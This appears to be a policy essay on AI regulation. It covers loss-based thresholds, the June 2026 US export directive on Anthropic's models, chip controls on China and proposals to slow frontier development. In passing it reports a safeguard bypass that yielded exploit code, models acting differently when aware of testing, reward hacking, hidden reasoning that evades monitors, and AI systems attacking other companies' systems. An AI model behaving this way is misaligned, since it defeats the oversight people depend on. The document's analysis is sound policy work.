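OpenAI has proposed measuring what pre-training achieves instead of how much compute it takes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recommends perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the pre-training loss, which would be about 0.69 in this example.

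overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

Under the proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass the next limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want developers to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

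Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss wouldn't become looser as training became more efficient. A loss of 0.70 would count the same even if a developer reached it with a sixth of the usual compute. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, which is earlier than most capability tests.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's own models demonstrate. 机器之心 gives these figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's index:

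| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes the same criticism and notes that OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

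Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no sacrifice, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of training. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the product would sell just as well. To get a worse score on a broad set of capability tests, the developer would have to either weaken its product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

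The third objection is that developers might respond to a pre-training limit by using much more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, its smallest current model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and its largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better as a result.

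However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models will improve too. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so the third objection is weaker than the first.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies because, as Mowshowitz points out, it depends on the test data and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Anthropic's figure for Claude 1, from March 2023, is 0.313, while OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, is 0.761. Taken literally, these figures would put Claude 1 far ahead of a model released more than three years later. Developers could solve this by using the same private test text and measuring loss per character, but a treaty would also need inspectors who could run that test on the actual model.

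Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. This would measure catastrophic danger much better than any count of operations, but only for developers that let the evaluators in. It would not help assess a targeting model on a drone, which predicts no text and would do badly on every general test.

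## Where denial and risk reduction need different settings

Separate thresholds would let a government deal with military and catastrophic dangers at different scales. But a control also needs rules about who must obey it, who is exempt and what would end it. The best rules for weakening a rival are often poor ones for preventing a catastrophe.

| Setting | Strategic denial | Risk reduction | Do the aims fit together? |
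|---|---|---|---|
| Whose training runs count | Those of rival states and their companies | Everyone's | They agree about rivals and can be reconciled for others |
| Height of the threshold | The computing power that would help a rival | The smallest run that could produce a catastrophic model | Can be reconciled with two thresholds |
| Movement over time | Up, as the frontier advances | Down, as training becomes more efficient | Can be reconciled with two thresholds |
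| Domestic companies | Exempt | Covered | Can be reconciled for cheap duties; conflict over limits that slow them |
| A rival that accepts safeguards | Still gets no chips | Gets chips | Conflict |
| End of controls | When the rivalry ends, or the rival no longer needs foreign chips | When developers can show that such models are safe | Conflict |

A government can put safety duties on every developer and add chip restrictions for rivals, since neither rule weakens the other. A shared training-compute threshold is harder to set because denial and risk reduction would move it in opposite directions. Suppose it starts at 10^26 operations for both. Export officials who care only about rivals near the frontier might raise it in line with computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's count. To keep covering equally capable models, a safety regulator would have to lower it about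 sixfold a year, if Ho and colleagues are right about efficiency gains. At those rates, after two years the export threshold would be 6.8 × 10^26 operations and the safety threshold 2.8 × 10^24, about 240 times lower.

Domestic companies can be exempt from chip licenses, as US-headquartered buyers are in Malaysia, but still be required to test their models. A few weeks of testing reduces the leading country's lead only slightly. A limit on how fast its companies may improve their models could reduce that lead much more, so a government that cares mainly about staying ahead would resist such a limit.

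Having two thresholds doesn't settle whether a rival that accepts safeguards should get chips. If China let inspectors into its data centers and tested every large model, its training runs would be safer, but more chips would still make China stronger.

Denial and risk reduction may also require controls to end at different times. If Chinese factories matched Nvidia's chips in 2030, American export controls would no longer deny China much, and chip companies would press to repeal them. Repeal would deprive a safety regulator of any license records it relied on, even though the models would be no less dangerous. If researchers instead found a reliable way to make powerful models safe, the safety duties could end while the US still had strategic reasons to withhold chips.

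### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government used an export control to deal with a problem that was partly about safety. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

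Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

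The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence agencies in countries of concern, which include China and Russia. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the danger in any detail.

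The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older models on the same tasks, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic's account is right, the directive did not deny China any capability that the bypass had exposed, though officials may have worried that someone would find a worse bypass later.

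The directive did not fit the problem well. A bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, yet the directive left Americans free to use the models. It also covered every Canadian and Japanese user, although one of its legal grounds concerned a short list of hostile countries. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce also treated online access to a model as an export, despite earlier advisory opinions that remote use of software is not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority.

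The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" and let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because officials could approve its few users by name. The government withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

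By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in the letter ending the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

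The controls began with worries about foreign intelligence services and ended with better safeguards and more testing, which help protect everyone. This suggests export powers can produce safety measures when a government has no better tool. But the promises came from one company after a private negotiation, and no law required its competitors to do the same. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

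The directive may also have made denial harder. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out that companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, so an American control on allies could increase the use of Chinese AI.

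### How far chip denial has slowed Chinese developers

Supporters of denial expect chip controls to help keep China behind in AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The think tank CNAS (2025) forecast that the capability gap should widen if technical trends continued and the controls increasingly hindered China.

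Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who has said that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* also cites his estimate that Chinese companies had to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. He was comparing Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips, to the H100.

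This penalty can be converted into time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a developer that needs twice as much compute as its rivals can wait for better methods to make up the difference:

ln 2 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years, or nearly 5 months

A fourfold penalty would take about 9 months to overcome. If progress were only threefold a year, a twofold penalty would take about 8 months to overcome and a fourfold penalty about 15. These estimates are rough because they assume that the developer can't buy more chips and that it learns of better methods as quickly as everyone else.

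Estimates of the actual gap are similar. In 2025, Scher and colleagues put it at about six months, and the 2026 essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts it at about eight. These estimates are too rough to show whether the gap has widened as CNAS expected. They also can't show how much of it comes from chip controls, since American developers may be ahead for other reasons, such as having more money.

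The controls have also leaked. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that news of smuggling and legal loopholes suggested that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had got through. This makes it hard to judge what strict denial would do. Supporters can say that the gap would be wider without the leaks, while critics can say that any such policy is likely to leak.

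Controls on chipmaking equipment may have had a larger effect. CSIS argues that Chinese chipmakers might have matched or nearly matched the world's leaders if the first Trump administration hadn't blocked their access to the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, had instead been stuck for years at the 7-nanometer generation. Even so, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and recommends pairing narrower restrictions with sustained investment at home.

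**Kimi K3.** A British and American assessment of a Chinese model gives a more detailed picture of the gap in one field. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its hacking abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

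| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent flaws in a browser engine that the model exploited to run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed attacks on that network, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which leaves a wide margin of error. Developers in both countries have released newer models since July.

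An official responsible for denial could be fairly pleased with these results. Kimi K3 failed every time at the most severe kind of attack in the benchmark, while the best American models succeeded about half the time. A safety official would notice that a model whose weights anyone can download had broken through a weakly defended network from start to finish, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and they would matter little once the weights were public. Gomes cites the AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes.

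A delay of six to nine months can be valuable in a military competition, because the rival is always that far behind. It does less to prevent a catastrophe, because the dangerous model is still built. The delay reduces that risk only if people use the time to improve defenses or make models safer.

### Slowing the frontier while keeping chips from China

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a hybrid regime that would use time in this way at home while keeping chips from China. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended outside testing of models above a compute threshold. Governments could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The essay also called for the US and its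 allies to tighten chip export controls and secure democratic leadership in AI, according to a summary by Fudan University.

By September, Amodei had concluded that testing would not be enough and that developers had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked another company's systems in July. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

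Amodei wanted the US government to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In November, he summarized his international aim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

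Some arithmetic shows why he connects the two policies. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, and says that a coordinated slowdown could provide it without giving up the American lead. If that lead is eight months, American developers could not delay by a year on their own without falling behind:

| Delay by American developers | Chinese delay needed to stay level | Chinese delay needed to keep an eight-month lead |
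|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 16 months | 24 months |

The Chinese delay could come from an agreement or from stricter controls. Existing controls already contribute to the eight months, so only tighter ones would add more. By the earlier estimate, a further doubling of the compute that Chinese developers need would delay them by about five to eight months, too little to preserve the lead through a one-year slowdown. A two-year slowdown would almost certainly need China's cooperation.

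*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a slowdown that depends less on customers' nationality. AI companies would log how they use their chips, publish the share that goes to each use, and let an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable, and the paper suggests capping that share at 15 percent. If the company had the equivalent of one million H100s, it would have to move about 490,000 of them to other work, such as serving customers or safety research.

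Unlike a training-compute threshold, this cap would also cover small experiments and AI systems that do research inside the company. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. They don't expect this to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to prepare a more durable arrangement such as Plan A, which needs China as a partner. The estimated delay is longer than the American lead, so a US-only cap would put American developers behind unless China also slowed down.

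Others would start with diplomacy. IFP, a think tank, wants the US to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them. Its recommendations followed a July letter from over 1,300 employees of AI companies, who asked the US government to build the capacity for an internationally coordinated slowdown. The Center for American Progress did not expect a treaty from the September talks, but urged both governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. The White House has since taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help both countries without either giving chips to the other.

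### The case for one regime

Belfield argues on practical grounds for combining the two aims, since they need much of the same equipment and information. He wants each advanced chip to have a unique ID and a registry entry, with random audits to check that the chips are where they should be. Data centers would also report how much they use their chips. Belfield mentions that auditors could check these reports by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

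Suppose auditors find that 10,000 H100s are missing from a site in Malaysia. Export officials learn that the chips have probably been smuggled, and the safety regulator learns that someone may be able to complete an unreported training run of 10^26 operations in about ten months. Because the same audit informs both, neither would want to pay for a separate registry.

The same customer checks can serve both denial and risk reduction. A cloud company that knows who controls a customer can turn away a front for a Chinese military supplier, and can tell a regulator which developer to ask for test results. Better security also helps with both aims, because a thief who steals a model's weights avoids both the chip controls and the safety rules. The research organization RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company yet met the third, which would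 probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

The other argument is that access to chips can be used as leverage. If access depended on certified regulation, as Belfield proposes, countries with little interest in AI safety might regulate large training runs to get hardware. The June directive offers some support for this, because within 18 days of losing permission to serve foreign users, Anthropic had new safeguards in place and had promised more testing.

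Anthropic and Amodei add that denial can itself make AI safer. Democracies have a large lead in computing power, and a developer that is well ahead of its competitors can wait for test results. Without export controls, it might have to choose between releasing a model early and letting a Chinese competitor overtake it. This is the best reply to the view that the two aims are simply opposed, but it works only if the leading developer actually slows down.

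### The case against

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wants to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead, while accepting that slowing AI will eventually require cooperation with China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues similarly from the American side that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

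This is a serious problem for Belfield's argument about leverage, since the US can't use chips to reward a country that will never get them. It could still use chips to influence Malaysia or Brazil, so a shared regime might spread safeguards among countries that aren't rivals. But those countries' training runs are probably not the most dangerous.

Amodei could answer that China would not need chips as a reward for slowing down, because an uncontrolled AI system would threaten it too. But China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage as well as a slower pace. Anthropic's own description of a workable slowdown, which CFR quotes, has several leading developers in different countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions". Equal conditions for training would be hard to combine with permanently unequal access to chips.

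Safety limits can also look like a pretext when the people who propose them would benefit from denial. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Some Western critics are suspicious too. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the June essay as Cold War logic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit Anthropic.

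A company's interest in a policy doesn't make the policy wrong, and Anthropic has accepted some burdens. It has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever those companies are located, according to Chhabra. Only the first step is much evidence against the charge of pretext. Refusing Chinese customers costs Anthropic money, but a company that cared only about denial would also refuse them.

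Binding limits on American developers would be more persuasive. Current federal controls restrict foreign buyers, but an American developer can train a model of any size without a federal license. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. If Congress passed something like it, Chinese officials would find it harder to say that the US wanted limits only for others. Some American officials would object that the limits were shrinking the lead the export controls are supposed to protect.

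Denial can also deprive safety regulators of information, because restrictions push some customers toward smugglers, as Gomes argues. A Chinese developer that can't rent from a cloud company in Singapore may end up with less computing power, so the policy can still work as denial, but regulators lose records that the cloud company could have kept. Supporters of denial can reply that those records were never going to an inspector, and under current rules they would mostly be right. But once a government wants such records for safety, it loses potential information with each customer it drives away.

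The most promising way to combine the two aims for China would be to make denial conditional. Salib recommends that the US be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that limits both countries. Such a threat gives China a reason to agree only if agreeing would bring relief, so the US would have to say in advance which controls it would loosen and what China would have to do. The January and November 2026 chip rules contain no such terms. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and expects a compromise between the two. That compromise could easily fail at both aims, for example if the US sold China more chips in exchange for trade concessions without asking for safeguards on the models trained on them.
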